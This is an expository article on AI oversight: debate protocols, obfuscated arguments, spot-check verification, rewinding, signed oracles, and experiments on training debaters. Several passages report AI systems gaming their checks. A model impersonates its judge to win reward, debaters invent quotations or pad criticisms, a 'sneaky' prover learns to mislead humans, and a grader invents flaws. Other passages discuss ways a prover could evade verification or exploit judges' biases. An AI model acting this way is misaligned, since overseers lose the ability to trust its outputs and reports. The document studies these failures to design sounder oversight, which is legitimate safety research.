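The result concerns a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which a leader commits to the strategy that does best against a follower who sees it and chooses the best response. Alice has to lead because Bob's probabilities are built to fool one particular Alice, and another with different skills might not be fooled. In training, this would mean updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

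At every equilibrium of this kind, including approximate ones, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. For ε = 1%, that is more than 95%. This is an average over the questions used in training, so Alice could still lie successfully every time on a particular question.

The guarantee requires that Alice can solve every sub-claim that comes up and that her splits are stable. Each condition may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. With ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and three splits (d = 3), that is one question in 25,600. A 95% guarantee therefore requires nearly every question to have a stable argument that Alice understands completely.

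Bob also needs more computing power than Alice. The theorem gives him a circuit of size

O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²),

where n is the length of the question, and each gate may consult Alice's own abilities. η is the most that a liar can still expect to gain. The factor 2^(3q) is 512 if Alice splits each claim into three parts, about a billion if she splits it into ten, and about 10^89 if she splits it into 99. For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a small constant. The factor 1/η² is large too. The equilibrium result needs η = ε/ρ^(d+1), so with the numbers above it is about 655 million. These are upper bounds, and UK AISI lists reducing them as an open problem.

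There is also no practical method for building this Bob. Every correction in the proof compares his numbers with the true answers, which would take exponential time to compute. UK AISI suspects that this is unavoidable. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a good enough estimator. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes one attempt, using a small model with a billion parameters, in which training did not find one.

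### Letting Bob object

In 2026 Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice again splits a claim into sub-claims, but now she also says which are true. Bob doesn't estimate anything. He can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses. If he doesn't object, he picks a sub-claim at random and the debate continues with that one. After d splits, the judge checks the last sub-claim.

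Their example is an AI agent that has written a social science paper and must justify a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 such papers, and Alice claims that 66 of them, or two thirds, meet both conditions. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Without having read any of them, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, just over 1/4, of picking one she is wrong about.

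If Alice instead claims that 50 of the 99 pass, one false entry would overturn the majority. A random check might find it only one time in 50, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. He can object to this argument without knowing whether it is true.

Suppose the debate has three levels. Whether a paper passes depends on a majority of 99 narrower questions, and each of those depends on a majority of 99 questions that the judge can answer directly. The full tree has 99³ = 970,299 questions at the bottom. If Alice claims two thirds at every level, a single run catches a false answer at the top with probability at least (1/4)³ = 1/64. After 300 runs, in which the judge answers 300 questions in total, the chance that every run missed the false answer is at most (63/64)^300, or about 0.9%.

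Larger majorities are easier to check, and narrow ones quickly become hopeless.

| Papers Alice says pass, out of 99 | Chance that one check finds a false entry, at worst | Runs needed with three levels to miss less than 1% of lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | 50/99, or 51% | 34 |
| 66 | 17/66, or 26% | About 270 |
| 60 | 11/60, or 18% | About 750 |
| 50 | 1/50, or 2% | About 576,000 |

### Measuring sensitivity

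For rules other than majority, Bob uses a quantity called *fractional block sensitivity*. He gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of sub-claims whose reversal would change the outcome has a total weight of at least 1. This quantity is the smallest sum of all the weights that meets this condition. Finding it means solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

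Bob can also use the weights to choose a sub-claim. If Alice's conclusion is false, reversing her false answers would change the outcome, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1. If the weights of all the sub-claims add up to at most ρ, and Bob picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, he picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17 and the others get zero, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. This total is the ρ in the definition of stability, so the two protocols accept the same arguments.

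If the conclusion holds only when one key experiment was sound and most of the papers support the conclusion, the experiment alone can overturn it. The experiment therefore needs a weight of 1, which raises the total weight to about 4.9. Bob then checks the experiment about 20% of the time and each of the 66 papers about 1.2% of the time. If a conclusion instead holds only when all q of its sub-claims are true, each sub-claim needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is q. Bob's best strategy is then to check one sub-claim at random, as with the thousand ranges.

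The new protocol has a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate because it holds for each individual question instead of on average. Honesty is also a *dominant strategy*, which means it works whatever the other side does, so Bob doesn't have to adapt to a particular Alice. An honest Alice always wins if she has a stable argument whose sub-claims she can answer, and an honest Bob almost always wins against a false claim if the debate is repeated enough times. Bob still can't make a true but unstable argument succeed. For example, if the limit is 4 and Alice argues that N is prime by dividing the possible factors into ten ranges, Bob will object whether or not N is prime.

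### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and his co-authors also prove that the number of checks can't be reduced much. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different, a checker who is right with probability at least 1 − ε must ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions. With three levels (d = 3), a sensitivity of 4 and an error of 1%, the minimum is 63 questions, compared with the 300 in the example. With a sensitivity of 50, the minimum is 122,500.

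The proof resembles the earlier one about the table of molecules and tests. However a checker chooses its m questions, there is a set of answers at the bottom of the tree that would change the conclusion if reversed, and the checker asks about at least one of them with probability at most m/ρ^d. The bound holds even if the checker can see the whole tree and has an honest Bob to help.

The bound counts Bob's questions together with the judge's, since Bob can learn about the answers only by consulting human judgement or his own predictions of it. It is therefore consistent with the protocol in which Bob points to one bad step, because although the judge answers only one question, Bob may first have to go through all 970,299.

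The result shows that better debate rules can't make an unstable argument easy to check when human judgement is a black box and the answers have no further structure. One way around the bound would be to use what Bob knows. He can tell that N is composite, for example, but can't use this against a particular range. Li and his co-authors suggest looking for protocols that use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or the limits on Alice's own abilities. Another way would be to open the black box, as the proof of IP = PSPACE does, but they doubt this is possible for human judgement. Chen, Kalai and Xi impose a similar stability condition on computations with a single prover.

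### Which arguments are stable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect low sensitivity where people weigh many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science and law. They also think people should distrust any argument that combines many fuzzy judgements and fails if one of them is slightly off. That is fair for fuzzy judgements, but a mathematical proof also fails if one step is wrong. For proofs, they suggest using the proof checker Lean, which would check the mathematical parts of a debate about a scientific claim.

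Law is a mixed case. Suppose a prosecutor must prove four elements of an offence, and each rests on a two-thirds majority of many pieces of evidence. The top split has a sensitivity of 4, and so does each split below it, so one run catches a false conclusion with probability at least 1/16. A few necessary conditions therefore leave a reasonable chance of catching the error, but with 40 the guarantee would fall to at least 1/160. UK AISI worries that most real arguments contain at least one point where a mistake would ruin the whole argument, such as the initial interpretation of the question. Long chains of such points are a bigger problem than a single one, which adds only 1 to the sensitivity under the current definition, provided that Alice states it as a sub-claim that she and the judge can assess.

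The physics debates suggest that they are common. The honest arguments were long, and an error in any one of their many claims could invalidate the whole argument. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no justification short enough or robust enough to check this way. Nobody seems to have measured how often experts could find a stable argument if the rules required one. An expert might be able to restructure a fragile explanation by adding separate lines of evidence for each weak step. Engineers similarly build reliable computers from unreliable parts, and UK AISI asks whether comparable theorems exist for arguments in ordinary language.

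### Whether the evidence is independent

Adding evidence helps only if the new evidence doesn't share the flaws of the old. Suppose each of Alice's 66 papers has a 10% chance of being wrong, and she loses her majority if at least 17 are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is about 0.02%. If all 66 papers use the same dataset, which has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance is 10%. In the worst case, where errors always come in groups of exactly 17, the chance is about 39%.

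The definition of stability already allows for that worst case, so linked errors don't break the theorems. The problem is the rule everyone agreed to at the start, that a majority of papers justifies the assumption. If 60 of the papers repeat one flawed analysis, and the judge finds nothing wrong with any of them individually, a perfect debate will certify that most papers support the assumption without revealing that those 60 amount to only one piece of evidence.

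An AI model that wanted to mislead people could supply many such papers, or many arguments of its own that look separate but depend on the same hidden premise. UK AISI considers this a critical way for oversight to fail, because each addition would make people more confident. It notes that human judges also share biases, which persist over time, so asking more people may repeat an error instead of averaging it out.

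Nobody has a general test for independence. For experiments, one can ask who collected the data and with what instruments, but for abstract arguments in philosophy or mathematics, it is much less clear what independence means. UK AISI asks whether a debate could settle whether sources are independent. Alice would claim that hers are, and Bob would try to name something they share. If he finds it, the judge can easily check it. But Alice's claim covers everything the sources might share, and an honest Bob may again suspect a flaw that he can't locate.

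## Can a strong model be checked without an honest opponent?

Debate protects the judge from a false claim only if the opponent finds the right reply. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues argued that this may be too much to expect, because it requires two equally capable models with the right incentives, one of them arguing for the truth. Guan and colleagues add that the judge of a debate in effect has one of the powerful models on her side, but oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any model can be trusted.

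Supporters of debate can reply that they train for honesty rather than assume it. A model that debates a copy of itself is rewarded for exposing the copy's lies, so lying should stop being a winning strategy. The two debaters are equally capable because they are the same model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that an honest debater with limited time can beat a liar with unlimited time, if someone can write out the reasoning.

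This reply works only if the opponent can find the flaw and get the judge to see it. Obfuscated arguments are the best-known obstacle, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues think debaters are likely to drift towards them in some settings. The forum post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* argues that if a liar can always find another convincing answer, a human judge can't tell whether the debaters have settled into honesty or dishonesty. A commenter suggested assuming that convincing lies can't always be found, but the author preferred the weaker assumption that they are harder to find during training, even if they always exist.

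### Spot checks on human answers

Chen and colleagues do without the opponent. In the caffeine review, a single prover would carry out the plan, predict how people would answer each question of judgement, and record every question with its predicted answer. The verifier would then ask people a random sample of those questions and compare their answers with the recorded predictions.

Suppose the review involves 5,000 judgements, and its conclusion stays the same as long as no more than 1% of them are wrong. To support a false conclusion, the prover needs more than 50 wrong judgements. If the verifier checks 500 judgements at random, the chance of missing every wrong one is less than 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The number of checks doesn't depend on the length of the review, so 500 would also be enough for a million judgements.

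Chen and colleagues call a computation *ε-robust* if its output doesn't change when up to a fraction ε of the answers it relies on are wrong. They limit their result to ε-robust computations because it has been proved that no single prover can save the verifier most of the work on every computation. They consider robustness a natural condition for human judgement, since people make mistakes and a conclusion that a few mistakes could reverse doesn't mean much.

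A wrong answer can also change which questions come later, but the definition counts only the wrong answer itself. A review would therefore not be robust if one early judgement, such as whether "learning" means exam results or long-term memory, determined which studies it considered and so what it concluded.

Chen and colleagues suggest making such tasks robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works well for a single weak point. If 103 people answer the question about "learning" and all agree, a liar has to change 52 of their answers to reverse the majority, or just over 1% of the new total of 5,102 answers.

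It doesn't help when any single wrong judgement can reverse the conclusion, as in a long proof. In a proof with 5,000 essential steps, one wrong answer (0.02%) is enough. If 103 people judge each step by majority vote, a liar needs only 52 wrong answers out of 515,000, or about 0.01%. Chen and colleagues leave open how to define redundancy precisely and which realistic tasks are robust.

### Checking the questions

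Comparing the recorded answers with people's answers is not enough. Suppose entry 212 contains the text of a study, the question of whether it has a clear flaw, and the answer "no". A person reads the text and agrees, but the prover may have attached a different study from the one the plan calls for. If it replaced every flawed study with a sound one, the conclusion could be false even though all the recorded answers were true.

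The verifier therefore has to check that each question it samples comes from the plan. If all the questions follow directly from the plan and the list of studies, producing them takes no human judgement, and the doubly efficient proof of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum can certify the sampled questions.

This is harder when questions depend on earlier answers. For example, the plan might include a question about how well a study measured exam results only if people have found no flaw in the study. Chen and colleagues sort the questions into levels, so that each question depends only on answers from earlier levels, and check the levels in reverse order. The prover first shows that the recorded answers lead to the claimed conclusion, and the verifier samples some entries. The prover then shows that the sampled questions follow from answers at earlier levels, and the verifier samples some of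 those answers. They repeat this down to the first level.

In each of these steps, the verifier reads only a few entries, so it can establish only that the record is *close* to one that would pass. The prover could exploit this by using a slightly different false version of the earlier answers in each step, chosen after seeing which entries the verifier requests. Each version might contain only a few false entries, but no single record would match them all.

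To close the loophole, the prover must send a checksum for each level before any questioning starts. Here is a small example with eight studies, where 1 means "flawed":

| Study | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the checksum is the number of flawed studies, 4, and the sum of their positions, 1 + 3 + 4 + 7 = 15. If the prover plans to lie only about study 2, it has to send 5 and 17. If it plans to lie only about study 3, it has to send 3 and 12. No two single lies produce the same pair, because the change in the count gives the direction of the lie and the change in the sum gives the study's position. Once the prover has sent 5 and 17, it can't switch to lying only about a different study.

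The verifier doesn't know the true answers, so it can't detect the lie from the checksum. The checksum only commits the prover to one version of the answers, and the spot checks limit how far that version can be from the truth.

Allowing for up to k lies takes about 2k numbers. If at most 1% of a million judgements are lies, that is 20,000 numbers per level. The verifier's computing time therefore still grows with the length of the computation, but people answer only about d/ε questions for d levels, ignoring logarithmic factors.

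A hash function greatly reduces the work. The prover sends a short digest of the whole record, then uses a method Joe Kilian published in 1992 to show that it knows a record that matches the digest, contains the right questions and leads to "yes". The verifier opens 2/ε random entries, or 200 if ε is 1%, and has people check the answers. If more than 1% of the answers in the record are wrong, thechance of finding none of them is at most 1/e², about 14%, and the verifier can repeat the procedure to reduce this. But the guarantee now covers only provers that can't break the hash function.

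Spot checks also have to be unpredictable. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) finds a further limit on public verification without randomness, even for robust computations.

### One question to a low-degree oracle

If the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree, the computation doesn't have to be robust and a single question is enough. Take an oracle that squares numbers modulo 97, and a program that asks it about 3 and then about 5. The prover commits to two polynomials, G for the questions and F for the answers:

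- G(z) = 2z + 1, so G(1) = 3 and G(2) = 5.
- F(z) = (2z + 1)², so F(1) = 9 and F(2) = 25.

The prover uses Kilian's method to show that the program asks certain questions and accepts if it gets certain answers. The verifier then picks a random point, say 10, and the prover reports that G(10) = 21 and F(10) = 53. The verifier asks the oracle for the square of 21, which is 441, or 53 modulo 97. This matches the prover's value for F(10).

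If the prover claims that the square of 5 is 26, it needs a different F. The commitment limits F's degree, here to 2, so the false polynomial can agree with (2z + 1)² at no more than two of the 97 points. One question therefore has about a 98% chance of exposing the lie. The real protocol uses far more points, which makes the chance of missing a lie negligible.

The program never asked about 21, so the oracle has to answer questions that don't come up in the actual task. A database can answer them through its low-degree extension, but a lawyer can't. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step towards handling any oracle that a simple machine-learning model can learn.

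### Rewinding the model

A verifier that controls the prover's computer can commit the prover to a single record of its computation without checksums or cryptography. In the protocol of Guan and colleagues, the prover works out the full record and encodes it so that any error spreads across many symbols. The verifier saves the prover's state at that point and restores it before reading each symbol, so the prover can't adjust its answer to the other questions.

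The verifier samples about 1.8/ε judgements, recovers the question and answer for each from the encoded record, and puts the question to a person. If ε is 1%, the person answers about 180 questions, and the chance of error is at most 1/3. The verifier can restore the model to its starting state and run the whole check again with new random choices, which quickly reduces the chance of error.

The traditional alternative to rewinding is to repeat one of the questions to a separate second prover, which gives a much weaker guarantee. Suppose the verifier reads 100 symbols and would catch a liar with probability 2/3 if the record were fixed. Rewinding keeps that probability at 2/3, while the standard argument for a second prover guarantees only 1/150.

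The honest prover's running time is roughly proportional to the length of the original computation. Once the verifier has read the program, its running time on each input depends mainly on the length of the input and output and on 1/ε.

Guan and colleagues also see an advantage in avoiding cryptography, because its unproven assumptions are coming under closer scrutiny with AI. They cite a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and an algorithm building on it that would take subexponential time to solve the elliptic-curve problem behind many digital signatures. Both results were still under review when Guan and colleagues wrote. Chen and colleagues' protocols rely instead on hash functions and lattice problems, whose security is also unproven.

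The guarantee still depends on the model having no memory outside the saved state, such as a file or shared cache it could write to. The verifier must also control the machine that runs the model. A developer can do this for its own models, but a customer who uses a model over the internet would have to trust the provider to restore it properly.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested how much work their protocol takes on a task adapted from the original debate proposal. The oracle is a small image classifier that receives only six pixels of a handwritten digit and identifies the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. The program queries the oracle on many random selections of six pixels from the same image. Each query checks whether the digit is, for example, a 5, and the program outputs "yes" if more than half of the answers are "yes". Each query is one *oracle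 gate* in the program's circuit.

The experiment used 50 images and increased the number of oracle gates from 2^8 (256) to 2^26 (about 67 million). On a typical image, about 81% of the selections gave the right digit, so a liar would have needed to change about 31% of the answers to reverse the result.

| Oracle gates | Verifier's questions to the oracle (median) | Verifier's time compared with running the program directly |
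| --- | --- | --- |
| 2^8 | 76 | 6,976 times |
| 2^16 | 76 | 46 times |
| 2^22 | 76 | 1.17 times |
| 2^24 | 78 | 0.39 times |
| 2^26 | 80 | 0.12 times |

The verifier asked roughly 76 questions at every size, with a chance of error below 2^(−40), or about one in a trillion. By the same formula, a task that was only 1% robust would need about 2,800 questions.

Checking was faster than running the program once the program reached about seven million gates. This comparison understates the benefit, because the classifier's answers had been computed in advance and each took less than a nanosecond to look up. If people had to supply the answers, the number of questions would matter far more than the computing time. The prover took about 60 times as long as running the program directly.

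The verifier didn't need a prover for this task, since, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge, it could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many selections itself. A prover becomes useful when the program processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, which this program didn't do. They also picked images on which the program was right and at least 12.5% robust at the smallest size, so the experiment doesn't show how common robustness is. It measured how much work it takes to check honest provers, and only the proof establishes that the verifier is protected against dishonest ones.

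### Checking without seeing the data

A spot check shows people part of the material, which may be confidential. For example, an employer may need to know that an employee is fit to work at heights, but has no right to read the employee's medical records. Cryptographers call a proof *zero knowledge* if it convinces the verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Such proofs exist for every claim in NP, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

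Chiesa and colleagues proved in October 2026 that they don't exist for some computations that consult an oracle. The table of molecules and tests is an example, since the verifier can't check the test results without learning which molecule they belong to. The theorem holds even if the verifier runs much longer than the original computation. It also rules out a weaker form of privacy, where the verifier may learn something about the secret but not enough to reconstruct it.

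Debate has the same problem. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can tell the judge. If only Alice knows it, Bob and the judge together amount to a single verifier who questions her, so the same proof applies. The theorem rules out only a method that works for all computations, so particular computations may still allow privacy.

Chiesa and colleagues avoid this problem with a *signed oracle*, which attaches a digital signature to each question and its answer. Anyone with the public verification key can confirm that the answer came from the oracle without asking the question again. A physician could sign her judgements, a laboratory could sign its test results, and trusted hardware could sign the output of a database or model.

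Sending the verifier the complete signed record would reveal the medical records, so the prover instead gives a zero-knowledge proof that it has a record in which every signature is valid and the program accepts. Checking such a record doesn't involve the oracle, so the ordinary theorems apply. To support a false claim, the prover would need at least one answer that the oracle never gave, and would have to forge a signature for it. Because even one false answer requires a forgery, the computation doesn't have to be robust.

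The check then depends on the signer, who sees all the questions and must keep them private, sign only genuine answers and protect the signing key. In the other protocols, the prover can predict most of the human answers, and people supply only the few that the verifier checks. With signatures, somebody other than the verifier has to answer and sign every question the program asks, so the caffeine review would again need all 5,000 human judgements. Signing therefore suits databases and laboratory tests better than tasks where human attention is scarce.

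### What each method relies on

Debate still needs the fewest human answers of these methods if people's answers are fixed and the opponent is honest. One answer settles the dispute, and in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' idealised model the verifier reads only a few dozen bits. The single-prover methods need more, but they don't require anyone to find the flaw. They also treat the oracle as a fixed function, whereas doubly efficient debate has a version for people who disagree with one another.

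A developer can inspect its own machines to see whether a model has memory outside the saved state. It is much harder to tell whether a plan written in prose is robust, or whether an opponent is really trying to find the flaw.

In the table, ε is the fraction of wrong answers that the result can tolerate, d is the number of levels of questions, and K measures how strongly small shifts in people's answers affect the outcome. The amounts of work are approximate and leave out the time needed to read the claim.

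| Method | What the verifier trusts | Structure required | What the verifier pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate, fixed answers | An honest opponent who can find the flaw | Written reasoning whose steps people can judge | One question to people |
| Debate, varying answers | The same | The same, with a small K | A large constant times K² questions |
| One prover with checksums | Its own random choices | ε-robust computation | d/ε questions, and computing time that grows with the length of the computation |
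| One prover with a hash function | Cryptography | ε-robust computation | 1/ε questions |
| One prover with a low-degree oracle | Cryptography | An oracle that follows a low-degree polynomial and answers at any point | One question |
| Rewinding | Its control over everything the model can remember | ε-robust computation | 1/ε questions, after reading the program once |
| Signed oracle | The signer and cryptography | Someone to sign every answer | No questions beyond a request for the public key |

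## Do the guarantees survive training and a judge who errs?

A theorem may guarantee that an honest debater can beat any liar, but a developer still has to train a model that plays the honest strategy. The theorems generally assume that the honest side can predict what the judge will accept. A model in training has to learn this from the verdicts in earlier debates. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) analyses this learning problem.

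In this model, a question arrives in each round. Alice proposes a yes-or-no answer and argues for it, Bob argues against it, and the judge gives a verdict. The judge follows one fixed rule from a list. The debaters know the list but not which rule the judge uses. The correct answer is the one that someone who knew the rule could defend against every reply. Nobody tells the debaters the correct answer, even afterwards, so they see only the verdict. The theory counts how often Alice proposes a wrong answer.

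### When opponents fail to learn

Suppose the same question comes up in every round, and Alice has two arguments, one strong and one weak. The judge gives the correct answer whatever Bob says if she uses the strong one, but agrees with Bob if she uses the weak one. Alice doesn't know the correct answer or which argument is strong, so she picks one of the four combinations of answer and argument at random and keeps it until she loses.

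If Bob always objects, Alice loses 1.5 times on average before she finds the correct answer and the strong argument. If Bob always agrees with her, she has a 1/4 chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument, in which case she wins every round and never corrects herself.

Bob might agree with Alice if the designers judge him by how many rounds he loses in the worst case. Against a perfect Alice he loses every round whatever he does, so every strategy counts as optimal, including agreeing with her. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose not counting Bob's losses in rounds that nobody could have won. In this example, that change is enough to make him object.

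It isn't always enough. In another example, the judge always answers one special question correctly, whatever the debaters say. The correct answer to every other question is "no", but Alice has to guess which of two arguments will win. Over a long series of new questions, she loses half the time on average. If Alice only wants to minimise her worst-case losses, she therefore gains nothing by winning more than half the time on the special question. She may keep guessing at random on it, even though she could learn the answer from any of the verdicts. Two debaters who cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake.

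The example is weaker than it may sound, because an Alice who remembers the verdict on the special question does just as well in the worst case. Some opposed debaters therefore meet the same objective and learn immediately. Ordinary training would also favour remembering the verdict, because it rewards average performance. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore cooperating debaters, but it isn't clear how to reward them, because their shared goal is to give correct answers and the trainer sees only verdicts.

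### Learned knowledge and computing power

In the same paper, Lechner and colleagues conclude that an AI's advantage over a human judge is more likely to be knowledge that people haven't acquired than, as is usually assumed, an ability to solve computationally harder problems. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a quantum computer can efficiently simulate any physical computer. Theorists doubt that quantum computers can efficiently solve NP-complete problems, so even a very advanced AI probably can't solve the hardest cases, let alone those in PSPACE. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve an NP-hard problem, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

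This objection applies more strongly to the 2018 theorem than to doubly efficient debate, where the honest debaters run in polynomial time. But the transcript that doubly efficient debate requires may not be able to include learned knowledge, which a model often can't break into steps.

### How a few wrong verdicts spread

So far the judge has followed its rule perfectly. Now suppose one question keeps coming up and has 100 possible arguments. Exactly one of them proves the answer if it is "yes", and none does if it is "no". Two cooperating debaters can try two arguments per round, so they need 50 rounds to try them all. If they alternate between answering "yes" and "no" during those rounds, they make 25 mistakes.

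Suppose the judge may overlook the valid argument the first 10 times it hears it. Debaters who allow for this have to try every argument 11 times, which takes 550 rounds. If they keep alternating, they make 275 mistakes, 250 more than if they had not allowed for 10 wrong verdicts.

Lechner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let d be the smallest limit on mistakes that a deterministic learner can guarantee with a perfect judge. For every d, there are problems where k wrong verdicts force any learner to make on the order of k·d mistakes. They also give a randomised method that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average.

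In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the supposedly correct answer after each guess. If k of those answers are wrong, a good learner makes at most k + O(√(kL) + L) mistakes, where L measures the difficulty of the problem. Over a long run, its error rate approaches the rate of wrong answers. In debate, the error rate may stay several times higher, because a verdict gives information only about the arguments in that round, and one wrong verdict can hide the only argument that would have settled the question.

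These are worst cases, in which the judge errs exactly where errors do the most damage. Fatigue alone is unlikely to produce that pattern, but a prover that benefits from the errors might.

### Training a model to convince a verifier

Training can do less harm if the verifier is fixed in advance, as it is for the self-proving models of Amit and her co-authors. For example, if a model factors numbers and the verifier multiplies the factors, the verifier will never accept 83 × 95 as a factorization of 8051, however badly the training goes. Poor training then reduces completeness but not soundness.

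*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the verifier too, an approach that goes back to the prover-verifier game in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, both papers study when an equilibrium of such a game is a valid proof system. With a trained verifier, soundness depends on how well the training went, since a verifier trained only against obvious false arguments may accept a more convincing one.

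In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions were correct. They also trained a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions and a "sneaky" prover to write wrong ones, much like Merlin and Morgana, with both trying to get the verifier to accept their solutions. As training went on, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky prover's, so training against a small verifier had also taught the sneaky prover to mislead people. A reader who doesn't know which kind of prover wrote a solution therefore can't take its clarity as evidence that it is correct.

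### Criticising the criticisms

A trained verifier may also give the right verdict for an invented reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a model to grade mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. The verifier listed the flaws it found and gave a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and its reward depended on how close the score came to an expert's. It could therefore earn the full reward for rejecting a bad proof while describing flaws that weren't there.

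A second model, the meta-verifier, was added to check whether the flaws the verifier reported existed and justified its score. The meta-verifier's average rating of these criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

The model that wrote the proofs also graded them. When simply asked to do this, it tended to grade its proofs as correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. In training, the proof's score counted for 76% of the reward and the quality of the self-assessment for 24%. A worthless proof therefore received up to 0.24 if the model graded it as worthless, and nothing if the model graded it as perfect.

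In the last two rounds of training, the models labelled new proofs without human graders. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any flaws the verifier reported. Like debate, this relies on it being easier to confirm a reported flaw than to find one. The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these solutions.

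But if no examination found a genuine flaw, the system labelled the proof correct. A proof would therefore have received full marks if every copy of the verifier missed its error, just as an obfuscated argument wins a debate when nobody can find its flaw.

### Training debaters against a weaker judge

Earlier experiments, such as those in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), trained debaters on reading-comprehension questions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate protects a judge that the model in training could learn to exploit. The Google DeepMind team trained a model on competition-style mathematics, with a smaller, fixed model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

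In the simplest version, Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her final answer was right. She soon learned to exploit the judge, and by 60% of the way through training, nearly all her solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or a critic. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

In the debate version, Bob criticised each solution before the judge decided. Both players were copies of the same model, and Bob won whatever share of the reward Alice lost. The judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two figures.

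Bob learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. A 150-word limit stopped this, but it also left him less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues improved accuracy, but that the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes a related failure in models trained on their own judgements.

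When the DeepMind team weakened the judge, Bob often invented quotations or falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply made the verdicts more accurate. In another test, the team rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side it favoured. He improved only slowly, although he could learn to recognise correct solutions. This counts against the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, since an honest debater has to persuade the judge as well as be right.

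### Errors that a prover can look for

The theory handles random error fairly well. Doubly efficient debate has a version for people whose answers vary, and *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) allows the prover and verifier to get different results from the same input. Errors that consistently go in one direction are much more harmful, as another example from Lechner and colleagues shows.

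Suppose the correct answer is the same for every question, and debaters who choose their arguments at random get a correct verdict three times out of four. If they always propose the most common past verdict, they can expect fewer than nine mistakes, however many rounds they play. Now suppose that in a third of the rounds the judge gives the wrong answer regardless of the arguments. The share of correct verdicts falls to 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, so the debaters learn nothing. If the judge tossed a coin in those rounds instead, the share would be 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, and the debaters could still learn the answer from the majority.

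Extra judges don't solve this if they make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a majority vote of nine AI judges was right 72% of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent, it would have been right about 94% of the time.

Optimisation also tends to find such mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training concentrates an AI's errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen without the model intending it, because training removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the rest.

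A prover could also search for a judge's biases by testing arguments on simulated judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, did something similar with debates about detective stories. They added jargon, padding, fallacies or misleading first impressions to one side's speeches, and kept a version only if it moved at least one of six language models towards that side and none away from it. In a study with 369 people, the manipulations moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

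### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Irving suggests a partial remedy in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may then replace human answers with his own, as long as his rule for choosing which to replace covers no more than that fraction of questions. If Alice's case depends on a human mistake, Bob can overrule it. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds no matter which fraction ε of the questions people get wrong.

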